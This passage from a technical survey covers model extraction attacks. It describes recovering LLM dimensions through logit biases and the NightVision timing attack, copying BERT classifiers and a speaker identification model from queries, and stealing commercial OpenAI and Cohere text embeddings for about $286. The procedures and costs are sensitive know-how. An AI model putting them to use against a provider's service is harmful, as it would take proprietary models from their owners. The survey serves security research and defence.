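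Hiding the effect of biases on the scores only partly prevents the attack. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model writes that token instead of the one it would normally write. The bias needed equals the difference between the two tokens' logits. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind tests many tokens at once and needs 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the attack that uses scores. It should still work in principle wherever a service accepts biases. As of mid-2026, OpenAI's help pages still listed biases from −100 to 100 for some models.

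Most providers now reveal less. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major company still offering log-probabilities, and only for a few models. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume a typical service that accepts no biases and returns only the log-probability of the token it has just generated.

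The NightVision attack still fills in a table of log-probabilities, but very slowly. The attacker writes about 20,000 strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, after which almost any token might come next. The attacker also sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 2, the highest value most services allow. Each prompt is sent up to a million times, and the attacker records the score of whatever token appears. The attacker then keeps a set of prompts and tokens for which every score is known, and estimates the rank of that table.

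On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, NightVision's estimate of the width was off by 23% on average. It was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. For the hardest models, the error was 49% to 64%, possibly because even the largest budget, about 800 billion tokens per model, was too small. That many tokens would cost $800,000 at $1 per million. To get within 30% of the true width, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the attack by Carlini and colleagues.

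NightVision also estimates the number of layers from the time a model takes to start answering. For long prompts, Ellis and colleagues approximate this as

time ≈ β · *L* · *ℓ*² · *h* + α,

where *L* is the number of layers and *ℓ* is the length of the prompt. They found α and β by timing open models whose design they knew. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by roughly half, even when the researchers supplied the true width. A commercial service adds delays from network traffic, other customers and unknown hardware, and they did not test the method on one. An attacker can therefore still get a rough idea of a model's dimensions, but no longer has a cheap way to recover the last layer of most commercial models.

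### When the attacker already has most of the model

Extraction is much easier when the victim model is a public encoder with a private last layer. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers of this kind, built on models such as BERT. They call the attack "grey-box" because the attacker can inspect the encoder but not the layer the owner added.

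If the owner has left the encoder unchanged, the attacker can run it on any text and obtain the vector *y* that enters the last layer. For each category *i*, that layer computes a logit *aᵢ* · *y* + *bᵢ*. The service returns log-probabilities, and the difference between those of two categories is

log *pᵢ* − log *p*₁ = (*aᵢ* − *a*₁) · *y* + (*bᵢ* − *b*₁).

The attacker knows everything here except the weights and biases, so the attack works as it did on the spam filter, with the encoder's vector in place of the word counts. BERT-base produces vectors of 768 numbers, so 769 suitable texts are enough. The solution gives only the differences between the categories' weights and biases, but those differences determine every probability. The texts can be ordinary, so the attack is hard to distinguish from normal use.

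The copies agreed with such victims on 100% of test items, but the victims weren't very accurate. With an unchanged BERT-base encoder, the sentiment classifier was right 75% of the time and the MNLI classifier 43%. When the owner fine-tuned the encoder as well, accuracy rose to 91% and 83%. The attacker's public encoder then no longer produced the same vectors as the victim's, so agreement fell to 83% on sentiment with 1,821 queries and to 44% on MNLI with 3,456.

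Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues then combined calculation with imitation. They first trained a copy on the victim's answers, as Krishna and colleagues had done, and then used the copy's encoder to calculate a new last layer from the same answers, without further queries. When the number of queries was a tenth of the size of the victim's training set, this was at least as accurate as imitation alone in 17 of 18 tests, but the gain was never more than 3 percentage points. The calculation depends on the quality of the copy's encoder, and with only 1,024 or 1,536 queries the combined method often did worse than imitation alone. The accuracy of one copy of a news classifier fell from 90.1% to 81.1%.

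### Learning a whole language model in theory

Theorists have asked whether an attacker could be guaranteed to learn an entire language model from queries. Liu and Moitra's result, introduced in the section on active learning, covers models that are low-rank in a stricter sense than the one used above. For each point where a text can be split, one can construct a table with a column for every possible opening and a row for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that opening. Their theorem applies if every such table has rank at most *S*.

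The attacker submits openings and receives random continuations, without scores. Liu and Moitra prove that an algorithm can then learn to generate text from almost the same distribution as the victim. With probability 1 − η, the copy's chance of producing any given kind of text is within η of the victim's. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in *S*, 1/η, the vocabulary size and the text length.

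At each position, the algorithm stores a small set of openings whose continuations can be combined to approximate those of any other opening. As it generates text, it updates the combination to match the text so far. Small errors would normally multiply with each token, so it corrects the combination at every step by solving an optimisation problem.

Real language models probably don't meet the assumption. Consider a model that can repeat any 20-digit number from its prompt. Each of the 10²⁰ possible numbers leads to a different continuation, and none of these is a mixture of the others, so *S* is at least 10²⁰. A bound polynomial in *S* is therefore too large to be useful. The last layer's low rank doesn't solve this problem, because it constrains the logits of one token at a time, not the probabilities of whole continuations.

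A more realistic assumption uses logits instead of probabilities. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built tables of the next-token logits after each combination of many openings and continuations. For a wide range of open models, tables of much lower rank approximated these well, and the last layer's narrow width did not explain this. They could also continue a prompt by combining a model's outputs for unrelated, nonsensical prompts. They proved that a model with such a low rank can copy text, so the example of the 20-digit number does not rule out the assumption.

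The same three researchers then proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) that an attacker can efficiently learn such models by querying their logits. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, produced readable but odd sentences, such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

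The proof does not extend to the models measured. It requires the approximation error to shrink quickly as the rank *d* increases, in proportion to a large power of 1/*d*. In OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the error shrank only as 1/*d*⁰·¹, so halving it takes a rank about 1,000 times as high. The algorithm also needs the logits of every token in the vocabulary, which commercial services do not return.

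## Copying a speaker identification model from audio

Researchers have tested extraction far less on audio than on text or images. In the main experiment, Afonja and colleagues tried to copy a speaker identification model, which takes a recording and picks the speaker from a fixed list. Most methods borrowed from images and text failed, and the attack that worked best needed 3 million queries.

The victim was a small convolutional network that processed about one second of raw waveform, or some 16,000 numbers, at a time. Afonja and colleagues trained it to distinguish 1,251 readers using 83,170 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. It was correct on 94.33% of test clips.

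The attacker's proxy data was VoxCeleb, which contains clips from YouTube interviews, also with 1,251 speakers. These speakers weren't on the victim's list, so the victim answered each query with the audiobook readers whose voices seemed closest. The copy had to learn from these answers to recognise readers whose recordings it had never received.

The attacker also had the unusual advantage of knowing the victim's exact architecture, training algorithm and settings such as the learning rate. In some experiments, the attacker even knew how many training clips each reader had contributed. Afonja and colleagues chose these assumptions to represent a worst case for the model's owner. They measured the copy's accuracy but not its agreement with the victim, so their results give little indication of how well a copy would predict the victim's mistakes.

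### Noise, blends and altered voices

The attacker sent VoxCeleb clips as they were, altered them first or replaced them with random noise.

| Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| VoxCeleb, 138,361 clips | 64.80% |
| VoxCeleb, 19,160 clips | 38.78% |
| Loudness changed by up to 20%, all clips | 69.02% |
| Loudness changed by up to 20%, about half the clips | 68.12% |
| Loudness changed by up to 50%, about half the clips | 65.21% |
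| Pitch shifted, about half the clips | 59.61% |
| Pitch shifted, all clips | 38.82% |
| Blends of two clips | 0.00% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00% |

Random guessing among 1,251 readers would be right about 0.08% of the time, so the copies trained on noise and blends had learned nothing useful. Random words had worked for copying BERT classifiers, but this copy had no pretraining, and the noise, which sounded like flowing water, contained nothing like a voice.

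*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) produces good copies of image models by querying them with generated pictures that show nothing recognisable. The pictures lie close to the copy's decision boundary and are spread evenly along it. Afonja and colleagues tried only plain noise, so more carefully designed artificial sounds might work better.

The blends probably failed because mixing two clips produces a recording of two people talking at once rather than a voice halfway between theirs. Blending helped with spoken commands in the semi-supervised experiments described earlier, but there the training program blended the correct labels in the same proportions, whereas here the victim model had to label the mixture.

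Afonja and colleagues suggest that shifting the pitch removes meaningful information from a clip. The shift can't have made the labels wrong, because the victim model labelled each clip after the shift. Perhaps the shifted voices were less like real ones, or the model assigned them to fewer readers.

Changing the loudness added at most 4.2 percentage points, less than the apparent effect of longer training. The copy in the first row was trained for 40 passes over its data. Another copy, trained on only 92,607 VoxCeleb clips but for 80 passes, reached 73.45%.

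### How many speakers the queries bring out

Afonja and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to low coverage, which they define as

coverage = number of different speakers the victim names / number of speakers on its list.

To test this, they gave the attacker two selections from the victim's own training data, equal in size but with different numbers of readers, and compared these with VoxCeleb clips.

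| Queries | Number of clips | Coverage | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, all readers | 19,160 | 98.3% | 80.06% |
| LibriSpeech, 200 readers | 19,160 | 49.3% | 37.58% |
| VoxCeleb, random selection | 19,160 | 54.0% | 38.78% |
| VoxCeleb, full collection | 138,361 | 73.2% | 64.80% |

With the same number of clips, the copy was more than twice as accurate when the queries covered nearly all the readers. Real training clips from only 200 readers worked no better than interviews with people outside the training data. An attacker therefore gains more from a few seconds of speech from each of many people than from hours of audio from a few.

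Coverage is a rough measure, however. With clips from 200 readers, the victim model output about 617 names, or 49.3% of the list, so more than 400 of those names must have been errors. A name output once in error counts as much towards coverage as one output correctly a hundred times, but it provides much less useful training data for the copy.

Variety also matters when copying image models. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) trained an image generator only to produce examples from every category. The attack did about as well as more elaborate ones and used much less computing power.

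### Do audio models learn less reusable features?

Afonja and colleagues looked for an underlying cause in the network's layers. They took some of the copy's layers from an already trained model, then trained the copy on the victim model's outputs for VoxCeleb clips. They started with only the first layer and added one more each time.

Giving the copy a pretrained first layer raised its accuracy sharply, whichever speech dataset the layer was trained on. Adding deeper layers raised accuracy further when they came from a model trained on the victim's full LibriSpeech data, but accuracy levelled off after the first layer when they came from models trained on VoxCeleb or parts of LibriSpeech.

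The researchers then repeated the test on a house-number classifier, using unrelated photographs as queries. Accuracy rose steadily with each added layer, even when the layers came from a model trained on those photographs.

The proposed explanation is that the first layer of the speaker model detects simple frequency bands, which are useful for any voice, while deeper layers represent the frequency patterns of particular speakers. In image models, early layers detect edges and textures, which later layers can combine to recognise many kinds of object. An attacker with the wrong recordings would therefore struggle to reproduce the deeper layers of a speaker model.

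The experiment covers only one audio task and one audio architecture, so it can't establish this for audio in general. Afonja and colleagues make no claim about music or environmental sounds. The image classifier was also a much deeper network of a different design and distinguished only ten categories. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

Newer speech models give another reason for doubt. *S-JEPA* (Ioannides, Kieback et al., 2026) compared encoders pretrained on general speech by freezing each one and training only a small network on top for each of three tasks. The same WavLM Large encoder supported both speech recognition, with a word error rate of 3.44% on LibriSpeech, and emotion recognition, with 70.6% accuracy.

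General training can evidently produce features that work for different speech tasks. The task dependence that Afonja and colleagues observed may therefore be partly due to using small networks trained from scratch on one set of speakers. This evidence is indirect, because none of the three tasks was speaker identification.

### Generating the queries

Since real proxy recordings brought out too few readers, Afonja and colleagues generated artificial ones. The attack runs as follows:

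1. The attacker trains a generator on VoxCeleb. This step uses no queries.
2. The generator produces 300,000 one-second clips.
3. The attacker sends all of them to the victim and records the answers.
4. A threshold rule limits how many clips the attacker keeps for each reader.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 up to ten times, for a total of 3 million queries, and trains the copy on the clips that remain.

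The generator was WaveGAN, which trains two networks against each other. One produces waveforms, and the other tries to distinguish them from real recordings. WaveGAN produces a whole clip at once, but its clips are low in quality and may lack variety. Afonja and colleagues also considered WaveNet, which sounds much more natural, but they found it too slow for an attack because it calculates one measurement at a time, or 16,000 steps for a second of audio. They concluded that many poor clips worked best, but they report no attack with fewer, better ones.

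The threshold is necessary because the victim assigns the generated clips very unevenly. The simpler version of the rule keeps at most α clips per reader. Suppose α is 1,000 and the victim's answers for three readers are distributed as follows:

| Reader | Clips after one round | Kept | Clips after ten rounds | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 400 | 400 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
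| C | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |

After one round, the copy would train on 50 times as many clips for reader A as for reader C. After ten rounds, the ratio would fall to five. The attacker uses the additional queries mostly to find more clips for rare readers, and throws away the surplus for common ones.

For each reader, the other version keeps at most β times the number of that reader's clips in the victim's training data. That data had about 66 clips per reader, so β = 10 allows about 660 on average.

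| Queries sent | Rule | Clips kept | Coverage | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Keep everything | 300,000 | 63.7% | 76.89% |
| 300,000 | β = 1 | 37,563 | 64.2% | 39.84% |
| 300,000 | β = 10 | 143,395 | 64.5% | 76.27% |
| 300,000 | α = 1,000 | 137,449 | 64.5% | 72.79% |
| 3 million | β = 1 | 60,607 | 78.3% | 57.82% |
| 3 million | α = 500 | 164,077 | 78.3% | 80.42% |
| 3 million | β = 10 | 231,270 | 77.9% | 84.12% |
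| 3 million | α = 1,000 | 222,593 | 77.9% | 84.90% |

The paper's abstract gives the best result as 84.41%, which differs slightly from the figures in its detailed results. Under either figure, the attacker discarded more than 92% of the answers. The α rule did as well as the β rule, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many clips each reader contributed.

Coverage explains only part of an attack's success in these results. With 300,000 queries, coverage was always about 64%, while accuracy ranged from 40% to 77%, depending mainly on how many clips the attacker kept. The 92,607 real VoxCeleb clips had higher coverage (85.5%), but the copy trained on them was less accurate than the one trained on all 300,000 artificial clips.

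Real recordings of the speakers the victim model was trained to identify were far more effective for copying it than artificial ones. When the attacker sent the victim its own 83,170 training clips, the copy reached 94.31% accuracy, almost exactly the victim's. The copy reached only 81.76% when the attacker instead trained a generator on those clips and sent 300,000 generated clips.

The remedy failed when Afonja and colleagues swapped the two collections. The new victim, trained on VoxCeleb, was right only 64.89% of the time. A copy made with real LibriSpeech clips reached 51.57%, while artificial clips from a generator trained on LibriSpeech gave at most 34.50%, even with 3 million queries. Coverage with the artificial clips was above 93%, so a shortage of names can't be the reason. The researchers suspect the cause was the victim's weakness or the nature of the data. A generator trained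 on clean audiobook readings may also fail to imitate the varied conditions of interviews.

### What 3 million queries would cost

Three million one-second clips amount to 833 hours of audio, so an attacker who sent them one after another at normal speed would need almost 35 days. Amazon's voice authentication service, Voice ID, cost $0.025 per verification when it launched, according to ID Tech Wire. At that price, the three million queries would cost $75,000. Using the 92,607 real VoxCeleb clips instead would cost about $2,300, but accuracy would be 11 percentage points lower.

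The number of queries is not extreme by the standards of image research. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) reports that earlier attacks with generated images needed about 20 million queries. But those attackers had no real data, while this one had a large collection of real speech.

Commercial services also work differently from the victim in this experiment. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* describes a service in which customers enrolled the voices they wanted to recognise, rather than relying on a fixed list of speakers. The service compared each new recording with up to 50 enrolled voices. The valuable part of such a system is the encoder, which turns any voice into a signature that can be compared with others, and a copy that recognises 1,251 particular people would not replace it.

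Microsoft planned to retire its speaker recognition service on September 30, 2025. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives May 20, 2026 as the end date for Amazon's Voice ID. Two obvious commercial targets have disappeared since Afonja and colleagues published their attack.

### Little direct follow-up

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable extraction attack on a speaker verification model or a keyword detector. Surveys reflect this gap. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) gives special attention to text, images and graphs, but not to audio. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) focuses on poisoned training data, adversarial examples, deepfakes and other forms of spoofing. Klysa (2025), in *Protection the Intellectual Property of Speaker Recognition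 Models via Audio Watermarking*, calls the protection of speaker recognition models "still rather unexplored" and excludes theft through queries from the thesis.

The closest later experiment, *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), targeted detectors of fake speech. It collected audio clips, had the detectors label them and trained a substitute on the labelled clips. The substitute detected fakes about as well as the targets did. This is a much easier problem than covering 1,251 speakers, because a detector gives only two answers, real or fake, and an attacker can easily obtain examples of both.

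Most other attackers of speaker recognition want to impersonate someone, which they can do without a full copy of the model. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), Duan, Qu and colleagues built substitute models from a few seconds of the target person's speech and synthetic versions of it, without querying the victim model. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2024) began their attack with a few hundred queries, and *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) relies on the similarity scores a system returns. With these methods, an impersonator has much less reason to make the millions of queries needed for a copy.

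### Better generators and public encoders

Speech generators are much better now than WaveGAN was. Current systems can imitate an unfamiliar speaker from a single short sample, and *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that developers already use synthetic speech as extra training data for speaker verification. An attacker could use such a system to produce thousands of distinct, natural voices, which might raise coverage with far fewer queries. If the attacker knew who was on the victim's list and had a short recording of each person, they could imitate those voices directly.

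Good synthetic speech still differs from real speech. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) trained a speech recogniser on cloned children's voices. The recogniser got 2.1% of words wrong on synthetic recordings and 16.4% on real ones. The cloned voices did help, since the original recogniser got 19.8% wrong on the same real recordings, but an attacker who tested a copy only on generated speech would greatly overestimate its accuracy. The experiment tested word recognition, and the gap could be larger or smaller for speaker identification.

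Public encoders could further reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) points out that many independent audio systems reuse the same few public encoders, although it did not test speech systems. If a speaker identification service were built on one of these encoders, the attacker would already have most of the victim model.

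The calculation from the previous section would then apply, provided the service returned precise probabilities for all speakers and the owner had not fine-tuned the encoder. With vectors of 768 numbers, 769 suitable recordings would be enough, however many speakers were on the list. Nobody seems to have tried this on a speaker model, but it would replace 833 hours of queries with less than 13 minutes of one-second clips.

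## Copying encoders: speech representations and text embeddings

The shortcut at the end of the previous section requires a public encoder. Some companies keep their encoder private and sell the vectors it produces, called representations or embeddings. OpenAI and Cohere, for example, sell text embeddings, which customers use to build applications such as search engines and classifiers. An attacker who collects enough embeddings can train a copy of the encoder.

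### Why vectors give away more than labels

A sentiment classifier returns a label or a few scores for each text, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns an embedding of 3,072 numbers. These numbers depend on much of the text's content, not just on what matters for one task. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) studies attackers who train a model to reconstruct a text from its embedding. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes six methods of this kind published since 2023.

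Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, compared two ways of copying an image encoder that had been trained on CIFAR-10 without labels. They trained one copy on the encoder's vectors and another on the labels it produced with a classification layer added. They then trained a single new layer on each copy for three different tasks.

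| Model | CIFAR-10 photographs | STL-10 photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim encoder | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Copy trained on vectors | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Copy trained on labels | 66.9% | 56.0% | 38.1% |

The gap between the copies was widest on house numbers. CIFAR-10's ten labels are all animals and vehicles, so they carry little information about digits, while the vectors also reflect shapes that matter for other tasks. *Can't Steal?* (2022) likewise found image encoders easier to steal than classifiers.

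Unlike a copied sentiment classifier, which can only rate sentiment, a copied encoder can support any task for which the original was useful, though it may not support them all equally well. Dziedzic and colleagues also copied an encoder trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. After 250,000 queries, the copy was nearly as good as the original at classifying clothing (90.2% against 91.9%) but much worse at sorting photographs into 100 categories (57.0% against 71.5%).

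### An attack on speech encoders

Hsu and colleagues applied model extraction to speech encoders. The victims were HuBERT Base and WavLM Base+, two public encoders with 12 Transformer layers each, and the experiments simulated a service that sold their output. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or training data, and the query budget is measured in hours of audio.

1. The attacker pretrains a small model on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, without labels. It has only two Transformer layers and learns to predict which group of similar sounds belongs in each hidden part of a recording.
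2. The attacker selects clips of 2 to 15.6 seconds from the same collection until they add up to 0.1, 1 or 10 hours.
3. The attacker sends the clips and receives the victim's vectors for each short slice of audio. The attack uses those from layers 4, 8 and 12, because different layers carry different information, for instance about the speaker or the words.
4. The attacker adds three output layers to the small model, one for each of the chosen victim layers, and trains it to reproduce the vectors.

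The copy minimises

Σₙ Σₜ [ −log σ(cos(*h*ₙₜ, *ĥ*ₙₜ)) + (1/*D*) · ‖*h*ₙₜ − *ĥ*ₙₜ‖₁ ],

where *h*ₙₜ is the vector from the victim's layer *n* for time slice *t*, *ĥ*ₙₜ is the copy's prediction and *D* is the length of the vectors. The first term depends on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the cosine into a number between 0 and 1. The second term, the L1 distance, is the average absolute difference between matching entries.

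Suppose the victim returns (1, 2). If the copy predicts (2, 4), the direction is right, so the first term, which depends only on the cosine, is at its minimum of 0.31 even though the prediction is wrong. The second term is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. If the copy predicts (2, 1), the cosine is 0.8, so the first term rises to 0.37 while the second falls to 1.

### Selecting clips by sound, difficulty or transcript

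Hsu and colleagues compared random clips with three selection rules. All three run on the attacker's own computer and use no queries.

The first rule picks the clips with the highest pretraining loss, meaning those whose hidden parts the small model predicts worst. The reasoning is similar to uncertainty sampling for text, but this rule doesn't need categories.

The second rule looks for variety in sound. The attacker runs the pretrained model on every clip and groups the resulting vectors into 250 clusters. Each slice of audio gets the number of its cluster as a token, and the program merges consecutive repeats. It then lists every run of three tokens, called a trigram. The Jaccard distance between two clips with trigram sets *X* and *Y* is

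1 − |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|,

or one minus the number of shared trigrams divided by the number of different trigrams in the two clips together. In this example, the attacker has already chosen clip A:

| Clip | Tokens | Trigrams | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 12, 40, 3 | 7-12-40, 12-40-3 | – |
| B | 12, 40, 3, 9 | 12-40-3, 40-3-9 | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| C | 5, 18, 22, 7 | 5-18-22, 18-22-7 | 1 − 0/4 = 1 |

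The attacker picks C next and continues as in K-center selection, a procedure also called farthest-point sampling.

The third rule requires a transcript of every clip. RoBERTa turns the transcripts into vectors, a program clusters the vectors, and the attacker takes an equal number of clips from each cluster.

### What a few hours of audio achieved

To test a copy, Hsu and colleagues froze it and trained a small model on its output for each task. The table shows accuracy on intent classification, which means identifying what a speaker wants done from a spoken command. The pretrained copy scored 77.91% before any queries. With unlimited queries, the copy of HuBERT scored 94.83% and the copy of WavLM scored 95.68%, while the victim models scored 98.34% and 99.00%.

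| Copy and choice of clips | HuBERT, 0.1 h | 1 h | 10 h | WavLM, 0.1 h | 1 h | 10 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained, random | 63.67% | 79.73% | 87.29% | 60.77% | 78.01% | 86.45% |
| Pretrained, random | 75.43% | 87.43% | 88.98% | 78.30% | 87.77% | 91.48% |
| Pretrained, transcripts | 76.19% | 84.29% | 90.17% | – | – | – |
| Pretrained, highest loss | 79.09% | 88.74% | 90.43% | 82.92% | 90.11% | 92.33% |
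| Pretrained, sound content | 77.54% | 88.72% | 91.27% | 79.41% | 90.40% | 92.17% |

Ten random hours of LibriSpeech, about 1% of the corpus, raised the HuBERT copy's accuracy by 11 points. Selecting the clips by sound content added another 2.3 points. That gain understates the benefit of selection, because one hour of clips chosen by either loss or sound content worked almost as well as ten random hours. Selecting clips by transcript did not reliably help, and with one hour of audio it did worse than random selection.

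WavLM is the more realistic victim because HuBERT had been trained on exactly the recordings that the attacker sent, whereas LibriSpeech could make up little more than 1% of WavLM's 94,000 hours of training data. The WavLM copies did about as well as the HuBERT copies.

The next table covers three other tasks. Diarization means working out who spoke when, and its figures are error rates, so lower is better.

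| Victim and task | No queries | Random, 0.1 h | Random, 10 h | Sound content, 10 h | Unlimited queries | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, keywords | 92.41% | 92.05% | 94.35% | 95.29% | 95.85% | 96.30% |
| HuBERT, emotion | 57.70% | 56.91% | 60.06% | 61.49% | 62.74% | 64.92% |
| HuBERT, diarization error | 7.86% | 9.15% | 7.18% | 6.93% | 6.76% | 5.88% |
| WavLM, keywords | 92.41% | 93.22% | 94.35% | 95.13% | 96.33% | 97.37% |
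| WavLM, emotion | 57.70% | 59.41% | 61.95% | 62.70% | 64.02% | 68.65% |
| WavLM, diarization error | 7.86% | 9.62% | 7.52% | 6.84% | 6.72% | 3.50% |

With only six minutes of random clips, the HuBERT copy did worse on all four tasks than before any queries. That is only about two dozen clips of the maximum length, and the copy probably adapted to them and lost some of what it had learned in pretraining. Many of the differences between selection rules are under two points, and Hsu and colleagues report a single figure for each, so some may be due to chance.

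### Where clip selection failed

Diarization improved little, and six minutes of queries made it worse under every selection rule. Even unlimited queries closed only 26% of the gap between the pretrained copy and WavLM, compared with 84% on intent classification, so more queries would not have solved the problem. The copy may have been too small, or audiobook clips with one reader each may reveal little about how WavLM handles conversations.

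Hsu and colleagues tried to improve the copy's performance on speaker tasks by choosing clips from as many people as possible. With WavLM as the victim, the copy scored 71.55% on speaker identification after ten hours, compared with 71.42% for random clips and 65.80% for no queries. After one hour, choosing clips this way did slightly worse than choosing them at random. The number of speakers mattered much more in the attack on a speaker identification model, where the copy had to learn the names on a fixed list. The WavLM copy only had to learn how the victim represents voices in general, and random clips may already have contained enough different voices for that.

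The advantage of selection also largely disappeared when the clips came from a collection not used in pretraining. There was no obvious difference between the selection rules and random choice on readings from the *Wall Street Journal* or on AISHELL-1, a collection of Mandarin speech. Both of the main rules depend on how the pretrained model processes each clip, and a high loss on unfamiliar recordings may only mean that the language or the microphone is new to the model.

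The Mandarin clips were still useful as queries. They worked slightly better than the English ones on diarization, though LibriSpeech usually gave better results on the other tasks.

The simulated service also returned the vectors of every layer, whereas a real one might return only those of the last layer. The paper reports no attack under that condition. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published another extraction attack on a speech encoder.

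### Stealing commercial text embeddings

For text, researchers have attacked commercial services. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, the companies' leading embedding models at the time. Customers use these models mainly for search. The encoder turns every document into a vector in advance, then does the same with each question, and the search engine returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's.

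An earlier paper, *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend* (Dziedzic et al., 2023), showed that an attacker could copy a sentence encoder with as few as one query for every 40 examples the victim was trained on. But according to Tamber and colleagues, that attacker knew the victim's architecture and training data, which an outsider usually does not.

Tamber and colleagues sent the services about 9.2 million web passages and search questions from MS MARCO, a public collection built from Bing searches. They held back 500,000 to check the copies. The copies started from BERT, with an extra layer to match the length of the victim's vectors (3,072 numbers for OpenAI and 1,024 for Cohere). Training maximised the average cosine similarity between the copy's vectors and the victim's.

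The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Training took 104 hours on one GPU for BERT-base and 268 hours for BERT-large, or roughly $77 and $198 at rental prices. The most expensive copy therefore cost about $286.

The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well a system places relevant documents among its first ten results. The web search tests use the same passages as the training data. BEIR is a collection of tests on other material, such as medical papers, financial questions and fact-checking.

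| Encoder | Cohere, web search | Cohere, BEIR | OpenAI, web search | OpenAI, BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 71.1 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| BERT-base copy | 71.4 | 45.9 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large copy | 71.8 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| BERT-large copy for questions, victim for documents | 71.2 | 51.9 | 69.1 | 47.4 |

On material similar to their training data, the Cohere copies matched the original. On BEIR, the larger copies of both victims kept about 89% of the victims' scores, though this varied widely between tests. On FEVER, which tests retrieval of evidence about factual claims, the larger Cohere copy scored 70.7 against the victim's 89.0.

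The last row of the table is for a mixed system, in which the victim embeds the documents and the copy embeds the questions. A customer who has already paid for the vectors of a large document collection could use such a system to process all further questions free of charge and without showing them to the provider. This works only if the copy's vectors are compatible with the victim's, so the result is also indirect evidence that the two models agree. For Cohere, the mixed system scored within a point of the victim.

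Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. With 100,000 training examples, the BERT-base copy of Cohere's model scored 67.5 on web search, while the copy of OpenAI's scored 59.4 and needed more than 400,000 examples to reach the level the Cohere copy reached with 100,000. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's encoder also started from BERT. Cohere had published a tokeniser of BERT's type, and the model's 512-token input limit and vector length both match BERT-large. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and the length of OpenAI's vectors, which are three times as long, may also have contributed.

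The researchers also concatenated the two services' vectors and trained one BERT-large copy on the result. It averaged 57.7 on six tests, compared with 56.7 for a copy of Cohere alone and 55.0 for a copy of OpenAI alone. Adding a second victim brought a similarly modest gain for sentiment classifiers.

### How small can a copy be?

More recent evidence comes from developers who distil open encoders into smaller ones. They have permission to do this, but some use only the teacher's final vectors, which are all an attacker would get.

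Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025), in *LEAF*, trained a student model with 23 million parameters on the vectors of a teacher with 109 million. Training used roughly 6.5 million texts and took at most 100 hours on one graphics processor. The student scored 53.9 on BEIR, 96.1% of the teacher's 56.1. An existing model of the same size, trained with the teacher's method and data, scored 50.9, so at this size imitating a good encoder worked better than learning the task directly.

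Vujanic and Rückstieß attribute part of this success to how much guidance a vector gives. Ordinary training for search only specifies which of two documents should be closer to a question, while a teacher's vector gives a target for every number in the student's vector. They found that training with small batches of 32 texts was enough.

The copy also didn't need to be exact. The average distance between the student's and teacher's unit-length vectors was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95. Search results depend on which documents are closest, so small errors often leave the ranking unchanged.

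*TALAS* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much of a copy's ability comes from the victim. A 22-million-parameter model was trained to imitate an open Qwen encoder with 600 million parameters, using stored output vectors. Averaged over nine tests of classification and sentence similarity, the small model scored 52.6 at the start, 68.8 after self-supervised training without a teacher and 74.8 with the full method. The teacher scored 79.3. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without any queries, but the teacher's vectors closed more than half of the remaining gap to the teacher.

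### Why defences for classifiers fit encoders badly

Researchers designed the best-known defences against extraction for classifiers. Dziedzic and colleagues examined five and found that each relies on something an encoder lacks.

| Defence | What it relies on | Problem with encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Altering scores to mislead the copy | Honest customers mainly need the right top label | A vector has no top label, and the provider can't foresee its use |
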